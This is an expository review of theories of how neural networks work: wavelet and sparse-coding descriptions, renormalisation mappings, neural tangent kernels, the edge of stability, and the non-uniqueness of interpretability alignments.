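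In 2013, Joan Bruna and Mallat reported state-of-the-art results on handwritten digits and textures using two rounds of filtering and a simple trained classifier. These images vary largely through shifts and small deformations, which the transform handles by design. Fixed filters did much worse than trained networks on photographs of objects, probably because two pictures of dogs, for example, differ in many ways that are not small deformations.

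Researchers later measured how much learning was needed to close the gap. In 2017 Edouard Oyallon and colleagues replaced the early layers of a modern trained network with scattering and got results on ImageNet comparable to those of ResNet-18, a standard 18-layer network. In 2020 Mallat's group added a single learned dictionary, with an unrolled sparse coding algorithm, between the scattering transform and the classifier. This combination of sparse coding and wavelets was more accurate on ImageNet than AlexNet, the trained network that had started the deep learning boom in 2012. A year later the group matched ResNet-18's accuracy with fixed wavelets in space and learned mixing only across channels (the outputs of different filters at the same position). In these networks, the spatial filters did not need to be learned, but other parts did.

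A researcher could find the operations used in either sparse coding or wavelet transforms in the formula of a ReLU network. A ReLU with a negative bias is a soft threshold, which is used in sparse coding. Two ReLUs without biases compute the modulus of a real number, because |v| = ReLU(v) + ReLU(−v). The wavelets in scattering are complex-valued, so their modulus requires a sum over more than two ReLUs.

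In 2022 Florentin Guth, John Zarka and Mallat ran an experiment that separates the two descriptions. They built image classifiers from fixed wavelets and learned mixing across channels, and varied the function between the layers. The classifiers matched the accuracy of ResNets of similar depth when this function was a modulus, which discards the phase of each wavelet coefficient (roughly, the exact position of the wave). Replacing the modulus with thresholds that make the coefficients sparse lowered accuracy considerably. This counts against the idea that ReLU works mainly by producing sparse codes. The evidence is weaker for ordinary networks, because the fixed wavelets may suit a modulus better than learned filters would.

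When Gregor and LeCun trained a sparse coding dictionary on patches of photographs, most of its atoms became short, oriented waves similar to wavelets. Researchers therefore cannot decide between the sparse coding and wavelet descriptions of a trained network by finding such filters in its first layer.

### Weight decay as a preference for sparse solutions

Sparsity can also come from training. Weight decay, a common technique, adds a multiple of the sum of the squared weights to the loss. In linear models it makes weights smaller but rarely zero. Parhi and Nowak (2023), in *Deep Learning Meets Sparse Regularization*, explain why it can produce sparsity in ReLU networks.

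The argument starts from the rescaling of the toy network described earlier. Unit B has incoming weights 0.5 and 1 and an outgoing weight of 2, so its squared weights add up to 5.25. Multiplying the incoming weights and the bias by about 1.34 and dividing the outgoing weight by the same number leaves the network's function unchanged but lowers the sum to 4.47, the minimum that rescaling can reach. This minimum is always twice the product of the outgoing weight's size and the length of the list of incoming weights (the square root of the sum of their squares). At the best solution, weight decay therefore penalises the product. If the incoming list has length 1, the penalty is just the absolute value of the outgoing weight, which is the type of penalty used in sparse coding. Unlike a square, whose slope shrinks as the weight does, an absolute value keeps the same slope all the way down to zero,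 so removing the last bit of a weight is still worthwhile.

In a network with one input and one hidden layer, each ReLU unit puts one bend in the graph of the function, and the product is the change of slope at that bend. Weight decay therefore favors the function with the smallest total change of slope that still fits the data well. Parhi and Nowak report that at least one best solution always has fewer bends than there are data points. Other solutions may be equally good, because splitting a bend into two half-size bends in the same direction leaves the total change of slope the same. A similar result for several inputs uses the Radon transform, the mathematics behind CT scans, and shows that weight decay favors functions that vary strongly in only a few directions.

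A sparse code has few active units for each input, whereas sparsity in Parhi and Nowak's result means that the network needs few units for all inputs together. A network could be sparse in one sense but not the other.

The rescaling is exact for ReLU. The rest of the argument requires weight decay on the weights but not the biases, at least as many units as data points, an extra linear connection from input to output, and training that reaches a global minimum. The last requirement is doubtful, since gradient descent can get stuck. Parhi and Nowak also mention early experiments in which an algorithm that applies the sparse penalty directly produced sparser networks than ordinary weight decay, with equal or better performance. Such a difference would be unlikely if both methods had found the best solutions to their equivalent problems, so ordinary training probably does not reach a global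 minimum. Many language models also use smooth activation functions, for which the rescaling fails. Parhi and Nowak say that much less is clear about the functions that result from training deep networks.

### Why many dictionaries fit

Sparse coding and wavelets both build functions from a dictionary. Bölcskei, Grohs and colleagues (2019) prove in *Optimal Approximation with Sparsely Connected Deep Neural Networks* that networks can approximate functions as well as any dictionary from a broad family called affine systems. The items in these dictionaries are shifted, stretched or otherwise linearly transformed copies of a basic function, or of a few functions built from it. The family includes wavelets, as well as ridgelets, curvelets and shearlets, which were developed to capture lines and curved edges in images.

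The proof relies on a simple construction. The function

t(x) = ReLU(x) − 2 ReLU(x − 1) + ReLU(x − 2)

is a triangular bump between 0 and 2, made from three units. A narrower copy, t(4x − 3), also needs three units, because the first layer's weights and biases absorb the stretching and shifting. A sum of M such bumps therefore needs 3M units. In the same way, if a network of fixed size can approximate the basic function as closely as desired, a network with a constant multiple of M weights can imitate any sum of M items from the dictionary. If the dictionary's error shrinks at a certain rate as M grows, the network's error can shrink at least as fast.

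Bölcskei and colleagues also show that networks face the same approximation limit as dictionaries. A file containing a network's connections and rounded weights is a compressed description of the function the network computes. If networks could approximate every function in a class with too few weights, these files would be shorter than the best possible code for the class. This argument assumes that the weights do not grow too quickly as the accuracy improves. When a dictionary in the family reaches the limit, suitable networks reach it too. Shearlets reach it for simplified images in which a smooth curve separates two smooth regions, so networks do as well.

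This result is much stronger than the universal approximation theorem, which guarantees a good approximation but doesn't limit the network's size. It also helps explain the pattern Charles noticed. A wavelet specialist and a shearlet specialist can each find a network of similar size that reproduces the results of their own dictionary, and both are right. But the result concerns which networks exist, so it cannot show that a particular trained network uses wavelets, shearlets or any other dictionary in the family.

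Bölcskei and colleagues also trained networks to see what gradient descent would find. They copied the layout from their construction, a weighted sum of small subnetworks that each produce a bump, and fixed the middle layer's weights. For an image with one straight edge, the error fell very quickly, and the most important subnetworks became ridges aligned with the edge. For a curved edge, doubling the number of weights can in theory halve the error, but plain training did not come close to that rate. They reached it only by training a large network of about 10,000 connections and then selecting the most useful subnetworks with the Lasso, a regression method that uses the same absolute-value penalty as sparse coding. Many of the selected subnetworks looked like shearlets, with large ones covering the smooth regions and small ones following the edge. The copied layout may have favoured this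 outcome.

When the basic function is smooth, the original theorem assumes that the network's activation function is a smoothed version of ReLU or one of certain other smooth functions. *Deep Neural Network Approximation Theory* (Elbrächter, Perekrestenko and colleagues, 2019) extends the theory to ordinary ReLU by letting the depth grow with the required accuracy. It also covers dictionaries made by shifting a basic function in time and frequency, which suit sounds and other oscillating signals. Its constructions repeatedly apply a triangular function to its own output, which produces a sawtooth. Each repetition doubles the number of teeth, so the number of straight pieces grows exponentially with depth. When the network approximates x² between 0 and 1, for example, each further step divides the largest error by four, and three steps reduce it to 1/256.

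Trained networks do not generally have this exponential growth. Elbrächter and colleagues therefore call the property their theory depends on "brittle" and describe the consequences for trained networks as a major open problem.

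## Networks described as physical systems and as kernel methods

Physicists often study systems with too many parts to follow one by one, such as the atoms in a magnet, by looking for the few quantities that matter at large scales. Their main method for finding those quantities is called renormalisation. A deep network also has many interacting parts, and some physicists have argued that its layers carry out renormalisation. Others have looked for the physics in the data rather than in the network. The kernel description comes from statistics, but it relies on an idealisation common in physics. It becomes exact as the number of units goes to infinity, and physicists similarly treat a gas as having infinitely many particles.

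### One step of renormalisation

The Ising model is a simplified model of a magnet made of spins, each either +1 or −1. In one dimension, the spins form a chain, and the probability of an arrangement is proportional to the product of e^(Kss′) over all neighbouring pairs s and s′. The coupling K is the interaction strength divided by the temperature. With K = 1, two neighbours are e² (about 7.4) times as likely to agree as to disagree.

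Renormalisation replaces a system with a coarser one that behaves in the same way at large scales. On the chain, this can mean removing every second spin. Take three neighbours a, b and c, and add up the terms for b = +1 and b = −1:

e^(K(a + c)) + e^(−K(a + c)) = 2 cosh(K(a + c))

This is 2 cosh 2K if a and c agree and 2 if they disagree, so agreement is cosh 2K times as likely. A direct coupling K′ between a and c would make agreement e^(2K′) times as likely. The two match when

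K′ = ½ ln cosh 2K

For K = 1, K′ is about 0.66. The remaining spins form another Ising chain, and the correlation between a and c is 0.58 in both chains. Further steps reduce the coupling to 0.35, 0.11 and then 0.01. The coupling approaches zero, which is why distant spins in a chain are almost independent at any temperature above zero.

A two-dimensional grid also has a critical temperature at which the coarse system looks like the original and correlations extend over all distances. If the temperature is even slightly higher or lower, repeated steps move the system away from the critical point. Physicists call quantities that grow under these steps "relevant" and those that shrink "irrelevant".

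### The mapping to Boltzmann machines

A restricted Boltzmann machine is a network with a layer of visible units v, which hold the data, and a layer of hidden units h. Connections run only between the layers. The machine gives each combination of unit values a probability proportional to e^(−E(v,h)), where the energy E depends on the weights and biases. Training uses no labels and adjusts the weights and biases until the machine produces visible values about as often as they occur in the data. Engineers built some early deep networks by stacking these machines, with the hidden units of one serving as the visible units of the next.

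Mehta and Schwab (2014), in *An exact mapping between the Variational Renormalization Group and Deep Learning*, connected such stacks to a method by the physicist Leo Kadanoff. Kadanoff's method attaches coarse spins h to the original spins v through an adjustable function T(v,h) and then sums over the original spins. If these have energy H(v), the probabilities of the coarse spins are proportional to

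Σᵥ e^(T(v,h) − H(v))

Mehta and Schwab relate a restricted Boltzmann machine to renormalisation, a method in physics for describing a system with fewer variables. Their renormalisation step sums e^(T(v,h) − H(v)) over the visible units v, where H is the physical system's energy and T is a function that couples v to the hidden units h. They set T(v,h) = H(v) − E(v,h), where E is the machine's energy. H then cancels, leaving Σᵥ e^(−E(v,h)), which, once normalised, gives the machine's probabilities for its hidden units. One layer therefore corresponds to one step of renormalisation.

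The algebra is correct, but it works for any weights, including untrained ones, because it defines T as whatever makes the two sums equal. Training affects whether the sum of e^T over the hidden spins is 1 for every v, which is the condition for Kadanoff's method to be exact. Under the mapping, meeting this condition means that the machine reproduces the distribution of the data perfectly. In practice neither is exact. Kadanoff's method minimises the difference in free energy, a single number for the whole system, while the machine's training minimises a measure of the mismatch between its distribution and the data's.

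The mapping also does not cover feedforward networks that learn from labels. *Holography as deep learning* overstates the result by claiming that deep networks in general map exactly to renormalisation.

Lin, Tegmark and Rolnick (2016), in *Why does deep and cheap learning work so well?*, objected that two systems can have the same free energy but different probabilities. For example, suppose a fair coin v has weight 1 for each side, for a total of 2. We then add a hidden coin h, with weight 3/4 for each of the two arrangements in which v is heads and 1/4 for each of the two in which v is tails. The total is still 2, so the free energy is the same, but v now lands heads three times in four.

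Schwab and Mehta (2016) answered in *Comment on “Why does deep and cheap learning work so well?”* that they had never claimed otherwise. Their condition applies to each v separately, and in the coin example the sums are 1.5 and 0.5 instead of 1. They admitted that a misprinted "if and only if" in their original paper may have caused the misunderstanding.

In the final version of their paper, Lin and colleagues replied that the stricter condition is also too weak, because it would count one fair coin as a renormalised version of another, unrelated coin. They argued that renormalisation needs someone to specify which features matter, such as the magnetisation, whereas a machine that learns without labels is not told which features matter. *Is Deep Learning a Renormalization Group Flow?* (de Mello Koch, de Mello Koch and Cheng, 2019) later made a similar point by constructing a distribution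 that satisfies the mapping's equations even though its hidden and visible spins are uncorrelated. So the mapping alone cannot show that a trained machine coarse-grains its data as a physicist would.

### Do trained machines follow the physical flow?

Mehta and Schwab trained a stack with layers of 1,600, 400, 100 and 25 units on simulated 40 × 40 Ising grids slightly above the critical temperature. The design did not specify which spins were neighbours, but after training, each hidden unit connected mainly to a compact block of spins, and the blocks were larger in higher layers, as in renormalisation. This is suggestive, but the training also penalised the absolute size of the weights, so each unit could have only a few strong connections. Since neighbouring spins tend to have the same value, many other methods that compress the grid using few connections would probably produce compact blocks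 too.

De Mello Koch and colleagues used a more demanding test, based on known laws of the two-dimensional model at its critical point. When the distance between two spins doubles, their correlation falls by only 16%, so it reflects large-scale structure. The product of each spin with the sum of its four neighbours has a correlation that falls by 75% over the same doubling and is more sensitive to small scales.

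They trained a machine with 100 visible and 81 hidden units and repeatedly passed arrangements back and forth between its layers. The results matched the first law well, but the estimates for the second did not converge, even though the same calculation on ordinary Ising samples gave an exponent of 1.02, close to the theoretical 1. The flow also seemed to approach the critical point, whereas renormalisation leads away from it. The number of spins stayed at 100 instead of shrinking as it does under renormalisation.

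This procedure reuses one machine, so its failure does not refute a claim about stacks. The same study also compared a stack with layers of 1,024, 256 and 64 units to a procedure that averages 2 × 2 blocks of spins. In both, each final unit was correlated with a compact patch of the original grid, and a measure of patch size declined with distance at a similar rate, apart from an unexplained offset in the network's results. In a larger machine, some hidden units were correlated with several separate patches, which block averaging would not produce. These machines apparently learn something like local averaging, but the evidence doesn't support treating the two procedures as the same.

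### Simple laws in the data

Lin and colleagues give a different physical explanation for why networks succeed. A greyscale picture with a million pixels and 256 levels of brightness has 256^1,000,000 possible versions. A table listing the probability that each one shows a cat would have far more entries than the universe has atoms, and a network with a few million parameters can represent only a tiny fraction of such tables. They argue that this fraction is enough because the data come from processes with simple laws, which lead to functions that networks can compute with relatively few parameters.

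In physics, the negative logarithm of a probability is often a polynomial of low degree. A general quadratic polynomial for a sound recording of 1,000 pressure readings has 501,501 coefficients. If only neighbouring readings interact, about 2,000 remain, and if the coefficients are also the same at every moment, only three remain.

Computing polynomials requires multiplication, and four hidden units can multiply two numbers:

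uv ≈ [f(u + v) + f(−u − v) − f(u − v) − f(v − u)] / 4c

Here c is the second derivative of f at zero. The constant and linear parts of f cancel, and the squared parts leave (u + v)² − (u − v)² = 4uv. With f(x) = eˣ, for example, c is 1. To multiply 2 by 3, the network can divide both by 10, apply the formula to get 0.0613, and multiply the result by 100 to get 6.13. Dividing both by 100 and multiplying the result by 10,000 gives 6.001. This improves accuracy without adding units, but the final weights have to grow. The construction needs a smooth f, so it does not cover ReLU, for which Elbrächter and colleagues had to add layers.

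Depth reduces the number of units needed to multiply many numbers. A tree of 31 such multipliers, with 124 hidden units in total, can multiply 32 numbers. Lin and colleagues prove that a single hidden layer would need 2³² units, or about 4.3 billion, if the Taylor series of its output has to match the product. The advantage depends on the data, because if each input is either 0 or 1, a single unit can compute the product by detecting whether every input is 1.

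Lin and colleagues also explain how renormalisation might help a classifier. In their toy model of images, the energy has separate terms for brightness, slope and curvature. Averaging 2 × 2 blocks multiplies the brightness coefficient by 4, leaves the slope coefficient unchanged and divides the curvature coefficient by 4. After three rounds the curvature coefficient is 1/64 its original size, so a classifier that needs only large-scale properties can ignore it. They call the choice of name "ultimately a matter of semantics" and ask whether the physics can provide concrete insight into learning algorithms.

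Their account is better supported than the mapping as an explanation of why small networks can be sufficient but, like the universal approximation theorem, it doesn't show that training finds a suitable network. The claim that simple steps generate the data is plausible for photographs and text, but nobody has written down the polynomial for a category of images such as pictures of cats. Treating networks as physical systems has therefore led to two different explanations, one about what layers do and one about where data come from.

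### Training as kernel regression

A kernel method makes predictions by comparing a new input x with the training examples xᵢ. A kernel K(x, x′) measures the similarity of two inputs, and the method's output is a weighted sum of K(x, xᵢ) over the training examples. The kernel is fixed in advance, so training only has to find one weight for each example.

A network seems to work differently, but small changes to its parameters θ have nearly linear effects:

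f(x; θ) ≈ f(x; θ₀) + ∇f(x; θ₀) · (θ − θ₀)

The gradient ∇f lists how fast the output changes with each parameter. One step of gradient descent on the squared error, with learning rate η, changes the parameters by −2η Σ rᵢ∇f(xᵢ), where rᵢ is the output for example i minus the right answer. The output for any input x therefore changes by about

−2η Σ rᵢK(x, xᵢ), where K(x, x′) = ∇f(x) · ∇f(x′)

This K is the neural tangent kernel. For the toy network with nine parameters, whose outputs are 3 for the input (1, 2) and 4 for (2, 1), the kernel is 27.25 between (1, 2) and itself and 22.5 between the two inputs. If the right answer for (1, 2) is 4 and the learning rate is 0.01, the formula predicts that one training step on (1, 2) will raise the two outputs by 0.545 and 0.45. The full calculation gives 0.552 and 0.456. Training on one input changes the output for the other because their gradients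 are similar.

The step also changed the gradients, so the first kernel value rose from 27.25 to 28.75. Kernel regression requires a fixed kernel. In 2018, Arthur Jacot and colleagues showed that the kernel stays fixed during training in the limit of very wide networks.

The reason is clearest in a network with one hidden layer of n units, whose sum is divided by √n to keep the initial output from growing with n. With 10,000 units, the divisor is 100. Moving one weight by 0.01 changes the output by about 0.0001, so if 10,000 weights each move that much in helpful directions, the output changes by about 1. The network can therefore fit its data while each unit, and so the kernel, hardly changes. As n grows, the necessary change in each weight shrinks towards zero. Random differences between units also average out, so the initial kernel depends on the architecture but not on the particular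 random weights.

With a fixed kernel, every training step adds multiples of the same K(x, xᵢ) to the network's output, so the total change is a weighted sum of kernel values, as in a kernel method. If the steps are small and training continues until the errors vanish, the result is the kernel regression solution plus a correction for the network's initial output. Theorists can then work out the expected error on new data from the kernel and the data, as Simon and colleagues explain. But in this regime the hidden activations for a given input barely change during training, so the network doesn't learn new features.

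### Is every network a kernel machine?

In *Every Model Learned by Gradient Descent Is Approximately a Kernel Machine* (2020), Pedro Domingos made a much broader claim, which holds even if the tangent kernel changes during training. He added up the tangent kernel's values over the whole of training and called the total the path kernel. He then showed that, for small steps, a network's final output is its initial output plus a weighted sum of path kernels, with one term for each training example. He concluded that deep networks essentially memorise their data and compare new inputs with it, instead of discovering new representations.

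Domingos's formula is correct, but his conclusion doesn't follow from it. In an ordinary kernel machine, each training example has one coefficient, which is the same for every input. In his formula, the coefficient is an average of the example's error signal over training, and the weights in that average depend on the new input x, as he acknowledges. If coefficients can vary with x, a single training example x₁ is enough to write any final function g in this form, by setting the coefficient to (g(x) − f(x; θ₀))/K(x, x₁) wherever K is not zero. Mehta and Schwab's definition of T has a similar weakness.

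The path kernel also depends on the training labels, because they determine the path. If the network learns a useful feature, the kernel reflects it. The formula applies whether or not a network learns features, so it is not evidence that networks don't learn them. It is more useful for tracing how individual training examples contributed to a prediction.

### How scale decides which description holds

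A network with three parameters can show both kinds of behaviour. Its output is a(w₁x₁ + w₂x₂), and its tangent kernel is

a²(x₁x₁′ + x₂x₂′) + (w₁x₁ + w₂x₂)(w₁x₁′ + w₂x₂′)

Suppose training has to add x₁ to the initial output, the two inputs are uncorrelated with equal variance, and the training steps are small. If the network starts with a = 0.1 and w = (0, 0.1), its initial kernel is 0.01x₁x₁′ + 0.02x₂x₂′, which gives the second input twice the weight of the first. After training, the kernel is about 2x₁x₁′ + x₂x₂′, which gives the first input about twice the weight of the second. If the network starts with a = 10 and w = (0, 10), it learns the same addition, but its kernel changes by only about 1% and still gives the second input about twice the weight of the first.

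Researchers call the first kind of training rich and the second lazy. Lénaïc Chizat and colleagues demonstrated both in 2019 in an experiment that Simon and colleagues repeated. A network with 200 hidden units was trained to imitate one with three. When the experimenters multiplied the larger network's output by 0.1, its weights grew and lined up with the directions that the three units used. When they used a factor of 30 instead, the weights barely moved, although the loss still fell.

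The difference affects how much data a network needs. Suppose the right answer is the square of one unknown combination of 1,000 inputs. A fixed kernel that treats all directions alike has to fit about 500,000 squares and products of inputs, whereas a network that finds the combination has to estimate only 1,000 numbers. Several teams have proved that networks which learn features need fewer examples than kernel methods on such problems. Simon and colleagues report that estimates from linearised networks often overstate how much data real networks need.

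Whether a wide network is lazy depends on how its output is scaled. If the designer divides the sum over 10,000 units by 10,000 instead of 100, the typical unit's contribution has to change by about 1 instead of 0.01 to change the output by 1. The units must then change substantially, even in the limit of infinite width. Greg Yang and Edward Hu extended this idea to deep networks in 2021. With their scaling rules, engineers can find a good learning rate on a narrow network and use it on a much wider one.

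The kernel frame therefore has an advantage over the sparse coding and renormalisation frames, because a researcher can compute the tangent kernel before and after training and see whether it changed. The result may differ between stages of one model's training, since recent evidence suggests that fine-tuning a language model (training it further on a narrower task) is nearly linear in the parameters.

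### A mechanics of learning

Simon and colleagues see these limits as part of an emerging theory that they call learning mechanics. It would predict aggregate quantities, such as the loss, instead of following every parameter. They present five lines of evidence:

1. Theorists can solve some simplified networks exactly. Deep networks without the function f, for example, learn the strongest relationships between inputs and outputs first.
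2. Limits such as infinite width explain when networks learn features.
3. Simple laws describe some measurements. Within one family of architectures, the loss on new data falls as a power of the amount of computation, the amount of data and the number of parameters.
4. Researchers can separate the effects of training settings. Doubling both the learning rate and the number of examples in each step, while halving the number of steps, often leaves the path of training nearly unchanged.
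5. Different systems behave alike. Image generators with different architectures can produce almost identical pictures from the same random noise.

These results are good evidence that parts of deep learning have regularities, but weaker evidence that a single theory will unite them. For instance, no theory can yet reliably predict the exponents of the power laws. Many theorists also assume that real networks are noisy approximations of infinite ones, which Simon and colleagues call the Discretization Hypothesis. They say it would be refuted if finite size turned out to have a general benefit that researchers could not obtain in any other way.

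They compare learning mechanics to physics, because it would explain training with equations, and mechanistic interpretability to biology, because it would identify the features and circuits that training produces. A theory of training might show interpretability researchers when it is reasonable to assume that features are directions in activation space, or that a circuit occupies only a small part of a network. Those researchers would in turn supply findings that need a mathematical explanation.

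Simon and colleagues also respond to several doubts about the project. They answer the complaint that networks are black boxes by pointing out that researchers can record every weight and gradient, so the difficulty is complexity. They expect limits and averages to make billions of parameters manageable, and they cite shared behaviour in response to the objection that networks are too diverse for one theory. They concede that the human meaning of a feature resists mathematical description, and leave it to researchers who take a more biological approach to networks. Their reply about complexity is the weakest, because researchers could measure everything and still not find simple laws. Simon and colleagues themselves say that most aggregate statistics don't seem to follow such laws.

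### The edge of stability

One of the laws they describe concerns sharpness, the curvature of the loss in the direction where it curves most (formally, the largest eigenvalue of its matrix of second derivatives). In 2021 Jeremy Cohen and colleagues trained three architectures on the CIFAR-10 images with gradient descent, using the whole training set at every step. Sharpness rose, then levelled off at or slightly above 2/η, where η is the learning rate. At a learning rate of 0.02, the plateau is near 100, and halving the rate doubles the plateau.

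The number 2/η comes from applying gradient descent to a quadratic loss. If the loss is ½sθ², its curvature is s and its slope is sθ, so one step turns θ into (1 − ηs)θ. With η = 0.02, 2/η is 100. If s = 90, each step multiplies θ by −0.8, so θ changes sign at every step but approaches zero. If s = 110, the factor is −1.2, and the oscillations grow. Real losses are not exactly quadratic, and Alex Damian and colleagues showed in 2022 how the growing oscillations push the parameters towards flatter regions, which reduces the sharpness. Nobody has yet explained quantitatively why sharpness rises in the first place in realistic networks.

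This law largely meets Charles's request for results that do not depend on the analyst's frame. A physicist and a statistician who compute the sharpness of the same network will get the same number, and both can check the plateau at a new learning rate. The law can also provide evidence against a description. With squared error, the loss of a linearised network is exactly quadratic in its parameters, so its sharpness never changes. If a network's sharpness rises during training with squared error, a fixed tangent kernel cannot fully describe it.

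However, sharpness depends on which weights the network uses to represent its function. Suppose a network multiplies its input by ab and the loss is ½(ab − 1)². The settings a = b = 1 and a = 10, b = 0.1 give the same function and zero loss, but the sharpness is 2 at the first and about 100 at the second. With a learning rate of 0.05, the limit is 40, so gradient descent can settle stably at the first setting but not at the second. The law therefore describes training rather than the function a network computes. It also applies in this form only when each step uses all the data, whereas engineers usually train large networks on small batches.

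Some of the proposed universal phenomena depend more on the analyst's choices. Simon and colleagues cite evidence that different networks represent data more similarly as they grow, even when some process images and others process text. But they also cite work from 2026 showing that this convergence depends crucially on the researcher's choice of similarity measure.

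## Theorems on why one network fits many descriptions

Charles attributed the variety of interpretations to the flexibility of neural networks. Several theorems suggest that flexibility is only part of the explanation. Many parameter settings give the same function, analysts can choose how to translate activations into the variables of an algorithm, and finding the smallest circuit behind a behaviour can take an impractical amount of computation. The choice of translation matters most for Charles's argument because analysts still have it after training has fixed every parameter.

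### Expressive power

George Cybenko proved the universal approximation theorem in 1989 for networks with one hidden layer of S-shaped units. Two years later, Kurt Hornik showed that the ability to approximate comes from the layered architecture and not from a particular choice of f. Moshe Leshno and colleagues found the exact condition in 1993. Let g be a continuous function on a closed, bounded region, and let ε be any positive number. If f is continuous and not a polynomial, some number of units n and some parameters satisfy

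|g(x) − (c₁f(w₁·x + b₁) + … + cₙf(wₙ·x + bₙ))| < ε

for every x in the region. Polynomials fail because adding polynomials of degree d never gives a higher degree. With f(x) = x², for example, a single hidden layer can only produce quadratic functions, however many units it has.

The theorem applies only inside the region, and the property it proves isn't unique to networks. Karl Weierstrass proved in 1885 that polynomials can approximate any continuous function on an interval, and *Approximation is expensive, but the lunch is cheap*, an essay on learning theory, describes Gaussian processes and lookup tables as rich model classes too. Suppose a function of one input between 0 and 1 never changes faster than its input. A table that stores the function's value at the middle of each of five intervals of width 0.2 is never wrong by more than 0.1. With five intervals per input, a table for ten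 inputs needs 5¹⁰ entries, or about 9.8 million, and one for 100 inputs needs about 8 × 10⁶⁹.

Depth is a better candidate than universality to explain why networks have attracted Charles's 22 kinds of analysis. Universality cannot be the whole reason, because lookup tables are also universal and have attracted nothing like as many. The essay argues that people can solve most practical problems piece by piece and step by step, and that deep networks suit such problems. For example, a table with the sum of every pair of 32-bit numbers would need 2⁶⁴ rows, or about 18 billion billion. The schoolbook method needs only eight rows, which cover the two digits in a column and the carry, and it uses them 32 times. It also produces intermediate results, the carries, whereas the big table gives the answer in one step. A deep network has intermediate results in every layer, so an analyst has much more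 to interpret.

No theorem establishes this link between depth and the number of frames. The evidence that depth reduces the number of units needed comes mostly from specially constructed functions, such as sawtooths, and the essay concedes that extending this evidence to real data requires assumptions about the world.

Expressive power also cannot explain why a single trained network would fit several descriptions, because fixing the parameters removes this kind of freedom entirely.

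### Redundant parameters

Two networks can compute the same function with different parameters. Swapping two hidden units along with all their weights does not change the output, so a layer of h units has h! equivalent orders. That is about 3.6 million for ten units and about 9 × 10¹⁵⁷ for a hundred. These versions differ only in how the units are numbered, and any circuit in one exists in all the others.

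Rescaling has more serious consequences because it changes the curvature of the loss, as the earlier sharpness example showed. A ReLU version of that example is the network w₂·ReLU(w₁x), with squared loss (w₂w₁ − 1)² for positive w₁. The network computes the same function at (w₁, w₂) = (1, 1) and at (10, 0.1), but the curvature in w₂, which is 2w₁², increases from 2 to 200.

Rescaling the weights of a ReLU network can change how flat the loss is around them without changing the network's predictions. Dinh, Pascanu and colleagues raised this in *Sharp Minima Can Generalize For Deep Nets* (2017) as an objection to a popular explanation of why networks do well on new data. Sepp Hochreiter and Jürgen Schmidhuber had argued in 1997 that good solutions lie in flat regions of the loss, where small changes to the weights hardly matter. Such weights can be stored with little precision, so the network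 has a short description and should be less likely to overfit. Dinh and colleagues proved that any minimum with some curvature has an equivalent whose largest curvature is arbitrarily large. In deep networks, rescaling can make many directions steep at once, so ignoring the few steepest doesn't help much.

Hochreiter and Schmidhuber measured flatness by the size of the connected region in which the loss stays low. Dinh and colleagues showed that this region is infinitely large for every minimum of a ReLU network with one hidden layer, unless all the weights in one layer are zero. By this measure, these minima are therefore all equally flat. In the example, the loss is low wherever w₁w₂ is close to 1. This region is a strip that narrows as w₁ grows, but the part between w₁ = 1 and w₁ = 10 has the same area as the part between 10 and 100, or between 100 and 1,000, so the total area is infinite.

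The objection shows that a network can generalise well at a sharp minimum. This is consistent with the observation, which Dinh and colleagues accept, that among the solutions standard training finds, those that generalise well tend to be flatter. Training is more likely to reach some equivalent settings than others. Weight decay, for instance, favours (1, 1), whose squares add up to 2, over (10, 0.1), whose squares add up to 100.01.

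Other researchers responded by redefining flatness so that rescaling doesn't change it, as in *A Reparameterization-Invariant Flatness Measure for Deep Neural Networks* (2019). In the example, multiplying the curvature in w₂ by w₂² is enough. The result is 2 × 1 = 2 in the first setting and 200 × 0.01 = 2 in the second, because a 1% change to w₂ has the same effect in both.

A measure that passes this test might still fail to explain generalisation. In *Sharpness Minimization Algorithms Do Not Only Minimize Sharpness To Achieve Better Generalization*, Wen, Li and Ma (2023) studied two-layer ReLU networks. They proved that flatness implies good performance on new data in some settings. In other settings, some of the flattest networks did badly. Algorithms that seek flat minima also failed in some of these settings, but in others they still found networks that did well, so something other than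 flatness must have helped. *A Function-Centric Perspective on Flat and Sharp Minima* (2025) likewise reports that both sharp and flat networks can generalise perfectly on synthetic tasks.

Analysts can remove most of the redundancy by rescaling every unit so that its vector of incoming weights has length 1, and then sorting the units by outgoing weight. Some ambiguity remains. For example, two units with the same incoming weights and bias can split their total outgoing weight in any proportion. But none of these changes turns a sparse coder into a wavelet transform, so redundant parameters explain little of the disagreement between frames. They are mainly a problem for measurements that depend on the scale of the weights, such as sharpness.

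### Free choice of translation

An analyst who claims that a network runs a certain algorithm has to say which part of the activations stands for each of the algorithm's variables. Causal alignment tests the claim with swaps. The analyst runs the network on two inputs, copies the part that stands for a variable from the second run into the first, and lets the first run continue. The analyst makes the same swap in the algorithm and compares the outputs. The interchange intervention accuracy is the share of swaps in which the outputs agree.

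A variable may be spread over many units, so analysts first convert a layer's activations into new coordinates, make the swap there and convert back. The conversion, called an alignment map, must be reversible. In most studies it is also linear, essentially a rotation. Sutter, Minder and colleagues (2025), in *The Non-Linear Representation Dilemma*, asked what happens if it can be any reversible function. They proved that every algorithm for a task then aligns perfectly with every network, under five assumptions:

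1. The possible inputs form a list, finite or infinite, as texts and digital images do.
2. Two different inputs never produce the same activations in any layer.
3. In every layer, some activations lead to each possible output.
4. The network has enough layers and units to hold the algorithm's variables in the right order, with at least one unit to spare in each layer.
5. The network solves the task.

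A small example shows how the proof works. Suppose a network receives two bits, a and b, and outputs 1 only if both are 1. Algorithm P stores a and then combines it with b. Algorithm Q stores whether a and b differ, and outputs 1 if a is 1 and the stored value is "no". Both give the right answer for all four inputs.

The alignment map assigns the activations for 00, 01, 10 and 11 the coordinates (1, 1), (2, 2), (3, 3) and (4, 4). Each coordinate alone identifies the input, so the first one can stand for whatever variable an algorithm stores. If we run the network on 01 but replace the first coordinate with its value from the run on 10, we get (3, 2), which no input produces. After the same swap, P has a stored value of 1 and b = 1, so it outputs 1. Q has a stored value of "yes", so it outputs 0.

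Since no input uses (3, 2), the analyst can choose which activations it converts back to. The analyst picks activations that make the rest of the network output 1 to support P, or 0 to support Q. The same method works for all twelve mixed pairs, so both algorithms pass every test. It also works for an infinite list of inputs, because more activations lead to each output than any list could use up.

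The map in this example is a lookup table containing the algorithm's answers. Sutter and colleagues call the construction a form of extreme overfitting and note that the theorem doesn't show that anyone could learn such a map from limited data. The two-unit ReLU layer described earlier also violates the theorem's second assumption, because it turns (1, 2) and (0, 2.5) into the same activations. But Sutter and colleagues prove that a transformer with random weights satisfies this assumption with probability 1, if its numbers have unlimited precision.

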